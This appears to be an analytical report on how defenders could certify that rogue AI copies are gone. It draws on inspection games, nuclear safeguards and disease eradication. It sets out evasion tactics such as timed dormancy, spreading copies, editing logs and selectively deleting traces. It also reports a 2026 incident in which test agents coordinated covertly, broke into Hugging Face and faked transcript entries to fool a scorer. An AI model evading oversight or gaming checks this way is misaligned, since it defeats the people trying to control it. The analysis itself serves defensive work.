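The defenders do better by searching more often where their searches work badly. If each difficult site has a 36% chance of being in the monthly draw and each easy site has a 7% chance, the hider's risk of being found is about 7.1% each month at every site. The residual probability after 36 months falls to 6.5%, with no increase in the number of searches. But if searches never succeed at even one site, and the hider knows of it, no weighting helps, because that hider is a perfect hider and the lower limit applies again.

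Bahamondes and Dahan's own game has several hidden items, such as consignments of drugs in a set of warehouses, and the seeker tries to minimise the average number that it misses. If the seeker searches ten of 100 equally searchable sites at random each month, it misses an average of 4.5 out of five items, whether they are together or apart. Their placement matters a great deal to a certifier, who needs only one detection to know that the threat exists. The monthly chance of finding at least one item is 10% if all five are in one site and about 42% if they are in five separate sites. Rogue AI copies that spread out to survive the loss of a few would therefore be easier to notice, even if they all reasoned identically.

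### Inspection games and samples of nuclear material

In hide-and-seek games, the target decides only where to hide. Inspectors more often deal with a party that might break a rule and can choose how. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the first phase of research on these inspection games from 1961 to 1968, when it dealt mainly with a nuclear test ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then led researchers to focus on nuclear material.

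In *Inspection games* (2002), Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir treat inspection as an extension of a statistical hypothesis test. An ordinary test compares a null hypothesis, such as that nothing is missing from a store, with an alternative in which something is. The alternative does not depend on the choice of test. In an inspection game, the other side chooses the alternative and can take the test into account. An inspector therefore has to judge a test by its chance of detecting the violation it is least likely to detect.

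The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces this problem when it checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot measure everything, so they measure a random sample of the items that the operator of a plant has declared. In its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) gives the basic formula:

**sample size = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up**

*N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable probability of missing a diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of items someone would have to falsify to obtain the amount of concern.

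Suppose a store has 200 identical containers, the amount of concern is eight containers' worth, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing it. Someone who empties eight containers creates eight defects, and the formula calls for 63 checks. (The formula is a slight approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation needs the same number or up to three fewer.)

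The diverter could instead take a fifth of the material from each of 40 containers. Checking 15 containers would be enough to include at least one of these with 95% probability, but inspectors would need a measurement precise enough to show that a fifth is missing. A quick check that detects only empty containers would miss this diversion even if inspectors applied it to all 200. Detecting a 4% loss from every container would require even more precision. The IAEA formula covers only the chance that the sample includes a defective item, and it assumes that measuring such an item always reveals the defect. When measurement error matters, the agency divides the sample among methods suited to large, partial and very small losses, so that the diverter risks detection however the material is removed.

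When containers differ in size, the diverter can also choose to empty the fullest ones and take the same amount from fewer items. This makes *D* smaller, so a sample based on the average container is too small. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines this problem with a model in which the operator takes everything from as few items as possible.

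### Why an inspector might announce the plan

An inspector can gain by publishing the method for drawing a random search plan, as long as the result of the draw stays secret.

In this example, a factory owner has promised not to make a banned substance, and an inspector decides each month whether to visit. A visit always reveals any violation. The table gives hypothetical payoffs, with the inspector's first.

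| | Owner complies | Owner violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −6, −9 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, +1 |

If the inspector commits to visiting with a probability of 10%, the owner gains nothing by violating, because a 10% chance of losing 9 cancels out a 90% chance of gaining 1. Without that commitment, an inspector who was sure that the owner would comply would skip the visits to save their cost, and the owner would then gain by violating. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. The inspector visits in 10% of months, and the owner violates in one month out of 15, just often enough to make the visits worth their cost. The inspector loses an average of 1.33 a month.

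Now the inspector publicly commits to letting a random device, such as a roulette wheel, decide whether to visit, with a 10% chance of a visit or very slightly more. The owner can check the odds on the wheel but cannot see the spin. Because the inspector can no longer skip visits when all seems well, the owner does best to comply every month. The inspector's average loss falls to 0.1, with practically the same number of visits. This result goes back to Maschler in the 1960s. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends it to an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an owner who can violate repeatedly. In that game, the inspector uses the same probabilities as without the commitment, and the owner complies as long as any inspections remain.

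Various international safeguards systems announce their inspection procedures in advance, according to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992).

How much inspection it takes to deter a violation depends on the stakes. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets out a general model in which the detection probability has to exceed *d*/(*b*+*d*), where *d* is the gain from an undetected violation and *b* is the loss from a detected one. If the gain and loss are equal, the probability has to be above 50%, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it has to be above 90%.

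Announcing the search method can deter the other side only if it has a lawful option it could prefer. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) defines effective safeguards as those under which a state's best strategy is to behave legally. A rogue AI copy that is already running outside anyone's control may have no lawful option it could prefer, since giving itself up could mean deletion. Announcing the method of a random search may not deter that copy, but it does no harm, because the *k*/*N* guarantee holds even if the hider knows the method. The announcement could still influence people, such as a hosting company tempted to ignore a suspicious customer or someone thinking of releasing a stolen model.

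### Trials of surprise inspections at nuclear plants

Random inspection has been tried in nuclear safeguards, where the number of plants grew while the IAEA's inspection budget stayed fixed. *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, by Sanborn and Lu, describes three trials at plants that made fuel from low-enriched uranium. The inspectors wanted to verify material that constantly moved in and out, without being there every day.

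At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came on a random schedule with two hours' notice. The operator was supposed to hold material at the plant for a fixed time after declaring it, so that in theory every item had some chance of inspection. The IAEA did not reach its goal of verifying all the material flows, because it had not put in place all the conditions this required. For example, the operator apparently did not have to commit to its figures before learning whether inspectors were coming.

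A 1993 trial at a Westinghouse plant closed this gap with a "mailbox declaration". Before knowing whether an inspection would follow, the operator faxed its figures to the IAEA and entered them into an on-site computer that would show any tampering. Inspectors made eight random visits over about six months. The trial was largely successful, but a small percentage of items left the plant or went into production before inspectors had a chance to check them.

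### Whether the conditions hold on the open internet

The guarantee of random search depends on the list of sites being complete, the search finding whatever is there, the draw being secret, and the target having no time to move once the search begins. A failure that occurs only in some months reduces *s*, and defenders can compensate by searching more or for longer. A failure that protects the same hider every month raises *h*, and the lower limit applies.

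The list is the least secure of the four for software on the open internet. At a nuclear plant, the operator has to declare its items and inspectors can count them. But a random sample of declared items cannot include a plant that the state never declared, which is one reason the IAEA also tests the environment for traces of undeclared activity. Nobody has a complete register of the computers on which someone could store or run an AI model, which would have to include private networks, machines rented for an hour, and disconnected disks. If defenders checked a random tenth of the machines on an incomplete list every month, a copy that knew the list would avoid the checks by staying on unlisted machines.

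Even a complete list can be too long to search effectively. The guaranteed chance of detection is only *k*/*N*, so a 10% monthly chance of finding a single copy among a million machines requires 100,000 searches a month. Ten searches a month for three years would leave the residual probability at 49.99%.

Defenders also have to recognise the copy when they search the right machine. Inspectors in the General Electric trial had a physical version of this problem. They could not measure complete fuel assemblies, so they measured the rods and traced them, as far as possible, into the assemblies. An encrypted file containing a model can look like any other encrypted file, and a running copy can resemble a legitimate program. If a search of the right machine succeeds only half the time, and the failures are random, the 10% monthly detection probability becomes 5% and the residual probability after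 36 months rises from 2.2% to about 14%. If the search fails because the method cannot recognise that copy at all, repeating it is useless. Defenders can make the search more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. Even when repeated searches have independent chances of success, the best search order is hard to work out. Researchers have studied that problem since the 1960s but have solved few cases, according to *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations (2023)*.

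Keeping the draw secret is more feasible, though it takes more than a good source of random numbers. A newspaper reported in 1997 that fines from fare dodgers in Munich covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors. Avenhaus's model of ticket checks predicts that fines should roughly cover the cost, and the city was already checking passengers at about the model's recommended rate. He suggests that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the check begins. Sanborn and Lu report that IAEA consultants raised a similar concern about nuclear inspections at a 1991 meeting, where they listed the confidentiality of inspection plans among the practical problems of randomisation.

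If the threat is software, a copy of it may have access to the defenders' systems. If there is a 20% chance that it can read every draw before the search, *h* is 20%, and the numbers are the same as in the first example of this section. Defenders can reduce the risk by making the draw at the last moment, on equipment that isn't connected to the network they are searching. They also have to keep the first steps of the search from revealing the draw.

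The last condition, that the target cannot move in time, is where software differs most from nuclear material. Two hours' notice was short enough to be useful at a fuel plant because operators cannot quickly move or alter tonnes of uranium. At plants that enrich uranium, the planned frequency of surprise visits depended partly on how long an operator would need to convert the equipment to make highly enriched material. A hypothetical 500-gigabyte model takes about 67 minutes to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second, so a copy that noticed an inspection with two hours' notice could be gone before it started. It could also return afterwards. Moving might leave traces, and *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* includes the length of time for which signs of misuse remain at a plant in its calculations. A copy able to erase its traces would shorten that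 time. (Choosing when to be active, rather than where to be, raises separate problems.)

The conditions are easier to meet inside a single company's data centres. The company has an inventory of its machines, and it could record the contents of all the selected ones at once, without warning, before anything on them could move. It could also use a mailbox declaration, committing to a record of which customer was running what on each machine before it learned which machines the inspectors had drawn. Inspectors would still need a way to recognise a copy, and the result would apply only to that company's machines. A copy that knew about the inspections would have a reason to rent computing power elsewhere.

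## Dormancy timed to outlast the search

A stored copy of an AI model that nobody is running sends no messages and uses no computing power, so surveillance that looks for activity will miss it even at the right site. Such surveillance can detect the copy only if it becomes active while defenders are still looking. Timed dormancy is inactivity that a threat ends when it expects surveillance to stop or weaken. Diseases and weeds can also lie dormant for years, but they do not time their return to the end of a search, so an eradication programme can outwait them.

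### Dormancy that programmes can measure

*Plasmodium vivax*, the most widespread human malaria parasite, causes a first attack of illness within about two weeks of an infectious mosquito bite. Some of the parasites stay dormant in the liver as hypnozoites and can re-enter the blood much later, causing a relapse. *Determinants of relapse periodicity in Plasmodium vivax malaria* (White, 2011) reports that tropical strains relapse about every three weeks if the patient took a drug that leaves the body quickly. In temperate regions the delay is around eight to ten months. *Vivax malaria*, which covers India, reports relapses two months to four years after the first infection and notes that strains with different relapse patterns circulate side by side.

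Much of this knowledge dates from the first half of the twentieth century, when researchers followed infected volunteers, soldiers, and patients whom doctors had given vivax malaria to treat syphilis of the nervous system. What wakes a hypnozoite is still unknown, according to *Primaquine for Plasmodium vivax radical cure*. Proposed explanations include timing set by the parasite's genes and outside stimuli such as infection with another pathogen, neither of which depends on whether health workers are testing for malaria.

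A dormant period of known length delays certification but does not prevent it. Suppose a threat, if present, stays dormant for 24 months and then faces the 10% monthly chance of detection used in earlier examples. After 36 silent months, only the last 12 count as evidence, so the residual probability is 22%, compared with 2.2% without the dormancy. It falls to 2.2% after 60 months, two years later.

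The longest delay can be hard to establish. The tropical Chesson strain usually relapses within weeks, but *Management of relapsing Plasmodium vivax malaria* reports that some of its relapses came after very long intervals. Drugs that linger in the body also delay the first relapse, from about three weeks to six or seven. Later relapses can be harder to detect, since *The prevention and treatment of Plasmodium vivax malaria* reports that successive relapses are increasingly likely to cause few or no symptoms. A programme can allow for these problems by extending the wait. It can also treat patients with 8-aminoquinolines, the only class of drugs that prevents relapses, so that fewer dormant parasites remain.

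Buried weed seeds pose a similar problem. They can survive in soil long after the last visible plant has gone, and they germinate in response to conditions such as light, moisture and temperature. Researchers can bury seeds of the same species, dig some up each year and count how many still germinate. The number of seeds in the soil also falls every year, as long as no new plant sets seed.

### What an announced end date tells the target

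The polio commission publishes its criteria and the minimum wait, which does no harm because a virus cannot use the information. But a strategic target that knows the wait is 36 months can stay inactive for 37. Publicly extending the wait to ten years only changes how long the target must hide. If it would hide that long, silence during the wait is no evidence of whether it is gone.

A file that nobody is running cannot detect that a search has ended, so to follow such an instruction the target has to set a waking time before it goes dormant or leave something active to follow events. With a fixed time, the dormant copy behaves much like a malaria parasite, and defenders who quietly search for longer than it expected will still be searching when it wakes. If something stays active, the copy can respond if the search is extended, but defenders have some activity to look for.

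### Containment until the threat is neutralised

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers dormant copies as part of a plan for responding to an AI system operating outside anyone's control. The plan's two main steps are containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the system needs to operate, which could mean isolating one data centre or, in the worst case, shutting down networks and power over a wide area. Threat neutralisation then removes the system itself.

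The second step is necessary because a contained system may still exist. Gruetzemacher warns that copies could lie dormant during containment and resume once authorities relax it. Relaxing it before neutralisation "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions", except that the revived system might have learned from its first failure.

Under the plan, if an interaction between AI systems accidentally runs out of control, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, and operators can restart them fairly quickly in a restricted "safe mode" while running diagnostics. If a system is working to undermine human control, the plan says authorities should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

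This principle is sound, but Gruetzemacher places detection and verification largely outside the paper's scope and does not specify what evidence would be enough to lift the measures. He argues that the response should still function when detection and verification work poorly. That is plausible for containment, since switching off a network restricts a system whether or not anyone has located it, but much less plausible for the decision to switch the network back on, which depends on knowing whether any copies remain.

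Delay also does far more harm to society than to a dormant copy, which loses almost nothing by waiting. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply shortages, and that the damage would grow the longer neutralisation took. The only sure method in the paper is to keep some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, or to replace the affected infrastructure. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do this unless the incident had already come close to an existential catastrophe. A rogue system would probably stay quiet in the meantime, which would make full restoration tempting.

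Gruetzemacher also considers two hypothetical tools for neutralising rogue systems, both proposed by Vermeer, a researcher at RAND. One is an AI program that hunts rogue systems, which would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. The other spreads quickly and competes with a rogue system for computing resources. This would do little to hinder a dormant copy, which needs only storage space.

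### Keeping the end date secret

If an announced end date helps the target, defenders could keep the date secret or choose it at random. Whether this works depends on what the target loses by waiting.

Suppose the search has a 3% chance of ending each month, so that it lasts 33 months on average, and a dormant copy cannot tell whether it has ended. A copy that wakes during the search is certain to be found, while one that wakes afterwards succeeds. But the copy may disappear while it waits, for example if someone discards the disk it is on. There is therefore a best time to wake, which balances the risk of being found against the risk of disappearing first.

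| Annual chance that a dormant copy disappears | Best time to wake | Chance that the search is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Month 23 | 50% |
| 5% | Month 69 | 12% |
| 1% | Month 119 | 3% |
| 0% | As late as possible | Close to 0% |

If the search runs for 36 months and finds nothing, defenders can rule out the copy in the first row, because it would have woken in month 23 and been caught. They have learned nothing about the other three, which would all still be dormant. A search that finds nothing is evidence only against targets that can't stay dormant until it ends.

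An AI system might have reasons not to wait. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems that expect developers to replace them soon may take significant risks. Defences might also improve so much while a copy is dormant that it could achieve little on waking. But these are guesses about a particular system's aims and beliefs, and a certifier would need evidence for them.

If a population needs just one survivor to start again, having many copies lets it wait far longer than a single copy could at the same risk of dying out. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 30% chance of disappearing every year, there is still a 99% chance that at least one remains after 15 years. By then, the chance that the random search is still running is only 0.4%.

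Defenders could instead announce that the search was over and continue it in secret. This might catch a target that believed the announcement. An ending is hard to fake, though, because a real one would show in other ways, such as staff moving to new jobs and restrictions being lifted. A target that suspected a trick could wait longer.

### What random inspection times can guarantee

Research on inspection games gives stronger results for random timing, but only where the violator has a deadline. Some of these games assume the inspector wants to find a violation as early as possible and the violator wants to delay discovery. Avenhaus and Canty analyse one such game in *Playing for time* (2005). Avenhaus and Krieger cover many variants in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), including a 1982 model by Diamond in which the violator cannot see the inspections.

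In the simplest version of Diamond's model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation, and the inspector can make one surprise visit before then. Without that visit, someone who started on the first day would have 12 months before discovery. If the inspector picked the date evenly across the year, the same violator would still have six months on average. The best method favours earlier dates. The inspector draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visits after a fraction

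**1 − e^(−u)**

of the year, where *e* is about 2.718. The visit then always falls in the first 7.6 months, and a violation lasts 4.4 months on average at most, whenever it starts.

A violator who can watch the inspections has an advantage, because starting just after one is safe. In that case, the inspector's best strategy is to space inspections evenly, on fixed dates. The table gives the average time to discovery, in months, when both sides play optimally and an inspection always reveals a violation already under way.

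| Surprise visits a year | Violator sees the visits | Violator does not see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

In a version of the game that includes penalties, Avenhaus finds that a hidden inspection also deters violations with a smaller penalty than an observable one. With one visit and no errors, the penalty has to outweigh the gains from 4.4 months of undetected violation, rather than the six months for an observable visit.

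For some violations, finding out late is useless. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus modelled these cases in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) using a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspections have failed in their purpose. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA's critical times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium, depending on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components.

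Suppose the year consists of *L* periods, each as long as the critical time, and the inspector visits in *k* of them. If an inspection misses a violation with probability *β* and there are no false alarms, an inspector who gives every period the same chance of a visit detects a violation in time with probability

**(1 − β)k/L**

This is the *k*/*N* guarantee of random search again, with periods of time in place of sites.

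Avenhaus and Krieger apply the formula to a night watchman. A theft from a museum takes 15 minutes, so a 12-hour night contains 48 periods. If a thief would lose three times as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, theft is not worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. That threshold corresponds to 12 rounds a night, or about one an hour.

Applied to software, the same formula calls for very frequent checks. If a copy needed only an hour after waking to transfer itself elsewhere, a year would contain 8,760 such periods. A 10% chance of catching it in time at one site would require 876 perfect checks a year, at random hours.

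None of these guarantees covers a violator who can wait until the inspections are over. A thief who expects the museum to dismiss its watchman next year can stay home until then. A violator can also wait out an inspector who has a fixed number of visits, if the violator can count them. In von Stengel's model, the owner complies as long as any inspections remain, and a violation becomes safe after the last one.

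Diamond's model avoids this problem by assuming that the violation starts during the year and that the final inspection will find it. This is reasonable for nuclear material, because stolen plutonium is still missing when inspectors take stock in December. A dormant copy might not have done anything yet, so the final inspection would have to find an inactive file.

The museum, moreover, only wants to prevent thefts, so if the thief waits forever, it loses nothing but the watchman's wages. A treaty inspector is in much the same position with a state that complies. But a certifier wants to know whether the watchman can go, and a quiet night with him on duty may be little evidence of what would happen without him.

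### Paying for a search that never ends

Permanent surveillance gives the target no end date to wait for. If defenders also randomise the timing of that surveillance, a copy that becomes active in any future year faces the same risk of detection as one that becomes active now. That may be enough to keep it inactive, which would prevent harm, but nobody could then say whether a copy still existed.

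Continued monitoring can also catch a revived population while it is small. Suppose one copy wakes, the number of active copies doubles every month, and each has an independent 1% chance of detection per month. Defenders would have a 92% chance of finding at least one within eight months. If the copies all avoided detection in the same way, the chance could be much lower.

The drawback is that a permanent search costs much more. At a 3% discount rate, its total cost in today's money is about 33 times its annual budget, compared with about three times for a three-year search. It would probably still be far cheaper than Gruetzemacher's indefinite containment, which would keep networks or other infrastructure out of use. But certification is meant to let costly precautions end, and a permanent search would keep one of them going.

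A permanent search also depends on future budgets. After ten years without a detection, a government might well decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. A target that expects this decision can wait for the search to end, though it would be less certain of the date than if the government had published a waiting period.

### How attrition makes waiting count

A dormant population may gradually lose copies while it waits, because storage devices fail, companies replace old machines, and the passwords and other credentials needed to reach an account expire.

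Suppose there are 1,000 unattended copies, each with an independent 30% chance of disappearing every year. After ten years, about 28 remain, and the chance that at least one survives is still almost 100%. That chance doesn't fall to 5% until about year 28. For a single copy, it would take a little over eight years. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds only about six and a half years, so a million copies would take about 47 years.

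The rate of loss matters more than the number of copies. The 30% rate is an assumption for illustration, and the table shows what happens to the 1,000 copies at other rates.

| Annual loss rate | Copies left after ten years | Years until the chance of any survivor is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 349 | 94 |
| 30% | 28 | 28 |
| 50% | 1 | 14 |

An average rate can mislead, as national surveillance figures did in Nigeria. If 50 of the 1,000 copies are on unusually durable storage and disappear at only 2% a year, about 28 of those 50 will still exist after 28 years. The chance that any of them survive would take about 340 years to fall to 5%. A certifier who relied on attrition would therefore need to know how long the most durable copies last, and measurements of typical disks would not be enough to determine that.

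The calculation also assumes that the copies disappear independently, which is false if they share storage. If all 1,000 are in one account and the only risk is a 30% annual chance that the account closes, the average number remaining after ten years is still 28. But the chance that any remain falls to 2.8% because they all disappear together, so shared storage helps the defenders in this respect.

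Shared storage can also stop the losses altogether. A well-run storage service keeps duplicates of its customers' files and moves them to new disks when old ones fail, so the files could survive intact even if every original disk were gone within a few years. Replacing hardware therefore removes a dormant copy only if nobody transfers the data, and the age of a data centre's machines is a poor guide to the age of the files on them.

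A population can offset attrition by making new copies, but this requires activity. Maintaining 1,000 copies at a 30% annual loss rate takes about 300 replacements a year, each of which might leave a record of a transfer, a payment or a login. If each replacement has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the population, the chance of discovery is 26% in one year and 95% over ten. A population of ten needs about three replacements a year, so its chance of discovery over ten years is 3%. Finding no sign of upkeep is therefore good evidence against a large population but weak evidence against a small one, unless defenders can make each replacement much easier to detect.

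Defenders may be able to raise the rate of loss deliberately. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator block the credentials an AI agent needs for its work. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. A copy that woke after its chip's licence had lapsed could not run on that chip, although the file would survive.

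The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to ensure that every advanced AI chip had the mechanism. A copy that became active years later could still use any chips without it, including those already sold, that still worked.

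## Suppressed signals and altered records

A dormant copy of a model avoids detection by leaving almost no trace, but running a copy uses electricity, moves data and adds entries to logs, the files in which computers record what happens on them. An active copy may be able to change those entries before anyone reads them. Removing, altering or faking the traces that detection relies on is called signal suppression. The polio calculations did not have to allow for it, because poliovirus cannot alter the results of sewage tests.

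### Who controls each signal

A signal's value depends on what the target can do to it. Editable signals are those the target produces and can alter, such as a log on a machine where it has administrator rights. Fixed signals are those it produces but cannot alter, such as the reading on an electricity meter outside its reach. Unsuspected signals are those it does not know anyone collects.

Suppose each kind of signal has a 10% chance per month of revealing an active copy that takes no precautions. If the copy edits the signal, that chance drops to zero. A copy can weaken a fixed signal only by doing less. If halving its activity halves the chance of detection, a 5% chance remains. An unsuspected signal keeps its 10% chance until the copy learns about it, after which the signal is either editable or fixed. The table starts from a 50% chance that a copy is present.

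| Signal | Monthly chance of detecting a careful copy | Residual probability after 36 silent months |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | 0% | 50% |
| Fixed, with the copy half as active | 5% | 14% |
| Unsuspected for 24 months, then editable | 10%, then 0% | 7.4% |
| Unsuspected throughout | 10% | 2.2% |

It is hard to arrange a signal that a hidden copy of the threat cannot change. Defenders can send each log entry to a second machine as soon as the first one writes it. This protects the stored entries, but a copy that controls the first machine may still be able to send false ones. A meter on the power cable does not rely on the machine's own reports, but it reveals much less about what the machine is doing.

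### Ten logs on one server

Suppose ten logs each have an independent 10% monthly chance of revealing a copy that doesn't tamper with them. Together, they have a 65% chance of revealing it in a given month. But suppose all ten are on the same server, and there is a 20% chance that a copy, if present, has administrator access to it. A copy with that access can edit all ten logs as easily as one, which makes it a perfect hider in the sense used earlier.

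| Records | Chance that a copy can edit them all | Residual probability after 36 silent months |
|---|---|---|
| One log | 20% | 17.9% |
| Ten logs on one server | 20% | 16.7% |
| Two logs under separate control | 4% | 4.5% |
| Three logs under separate control | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The nine extra logs reduce the residual probability by about one percentage point. They would help defenders detect a copy sooner if it lacks administrator access, but against an intruder with that access they count as a single channel. A second log that the intruder would have to break into separately would help far more.

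The lower rows assume that access to one log does not make access to the next more likely. That assumption is false for two logs in different buildings if the same password opens both. To count channels properly, defenders would have to identify who could change each record, then count all the records that one intruder could reach as a single channel.

### Positive controls in polio surveillance

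An empty record can also mean that reporting has broken down. A positive control is a known signal, natural or planted, that working surveillance should detect. For polio programmes, the background rate of paralysis from other causes, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, is a natural control. The World Health Organization expects a working system to find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and at least two in regions where polio is endemic.

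At the lower rate, a district with 500,000 children should report about five cases a year. If reporting works, the chance of a year with none is only 0.7%, so a year without reports suggests a fault. In a district with 50,000 children, that chance is 61%, so health officials need to combine several districts or years before the check is useful. The rate also tests only the early steps, in which someone notices the paralysis and reports it. Laboratories can check later steps by looking for other intestinal viruses in the stool samples, since those would also be lost if a sample spoiled on the way.

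Defenders looking for rogue AI copies could plant controls, which are harmless test programs that imitate some of a rogue copy's behaviour. They could run these without telling the monitoring staff and count how many the staff notice.

Controls of this kind cannot rule out a selective adversary, which lets the control signals through and removes only its own. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitoring has failed completely for ordinary reasons, and a separate 20% chance that a copy, if present, can delete its own traces. If neither is the case, the monitoring has a 10% chance each month of detecting a copy that is present. After 36 months without a detection, the probability that a copy remains is 27%. If the controls then show that the monitoring works, the probability falls to 18%. Further successful controls cannot reduce it, because they do not test whether a copy is deleting its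 traces.

More realistic controls do not solve this, because a copy need only recognise its own traces to remove them. They do help against cruder suppression. A copy that blocked every alert of a certain type would also block the planted ones, and their absence would reveal the suppression. Copies that tried to hide each other's traces without knowing exactly which were theirs could also hide planted ones and be detected in the same way.

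People have also suppressed reports selectively. In 1976, the Mogadishu hospital reported smallpox from only one of its two patient areas. Cases kept appearing in the official figures, so a check on whether reporting still worked would have passed.

### An investigation of agents that altered their records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written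 reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

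The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

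Within hours of setting up this message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data without breaking in. They did not simply submit it because they believed, from a published paper about ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents put great effort into fooling the scorer they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it.

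This was strategic concealment, planned around a published description that did not even match the surveillance they faced.

### What the agents altered, and whom they meant to fool

Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained faked entries, which did not match what the computer had done. All the faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

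Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* reports that some agents edited or deleted logs within their reach, although they realised that the transcripts came from elsewhere. They could not reach the stored transcripts, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier entry. Agents also faked entries, but these were already false when the system recorded them, so protecting the stored copy did not help.

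The agents showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, and a search found none planning to disguise it. This is odd, because a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read their plans to cheat. The investigators are not sure why, but suggest that training may have left the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, or that the ExploitGym paper misled them about what a scorer would look at.

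Whenever agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter a transcript, they meant to trick the automated scorer, not human investigators. They also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious code. This evidence about motive is only as reliable as the agents' recorded reasoning.

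The agents' motive offers a certifier little reassurance, because the people investigating the incident relied on the same transcripts that the agents wanted the scorer to misread. And if the agents were hardly trying to hide from humans, the incident cannot show how easily humans would detect agents that were trying to.

Unlike the paid informants in Somalia's smallpox outbreaks, no agent informed on the others. About 1,200 agents knew of the message board, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some noted in their reasoning that they had no obvious way to reach one.

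### Signals that reached OpenAI

Some signals got through before the attack. On 4 July agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation. The load was a fixed signal, since the agents could have avoided it only by doing less. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

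A signal raises the chance of detection only if somebody acts on it. If an alert has a 90% chance of going off but staff follow up only one alert in five, the chance of detection is 18%.

OpenAI's response also destroyed evidence. On 6 July the company replaced the package store with a new one, which by its account erased every message agents had left in the old one. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests were leaving messages again.

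### How well the investigators could search

The first search for deception missed the faked entries. The investigators discovered them only during the last visit, while following up on an earlier search, and then designed a search for tampering. That search found the 96 cases but missed several that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The known cases served as accidental positive controls, and because the search missed some of them, 7% was probably too low.

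Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule that out. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. Signs of malice in a transcript can therefore be lost when the model summarising it adopts the agent's point of view.

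### Tracing 100 messages back to their authors

The investigators also needed to know how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test that set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It later searched for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

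For the combined set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding shared files. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and matched six more to an agent or its automated script without finding the action. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many were incomplete.

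Those conclusions fit the numbers, although a sample of 100 leaves some room for error. With one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95% at the usual confidence level. For the 93 messages with a known action, the range is about 86% to 97%.

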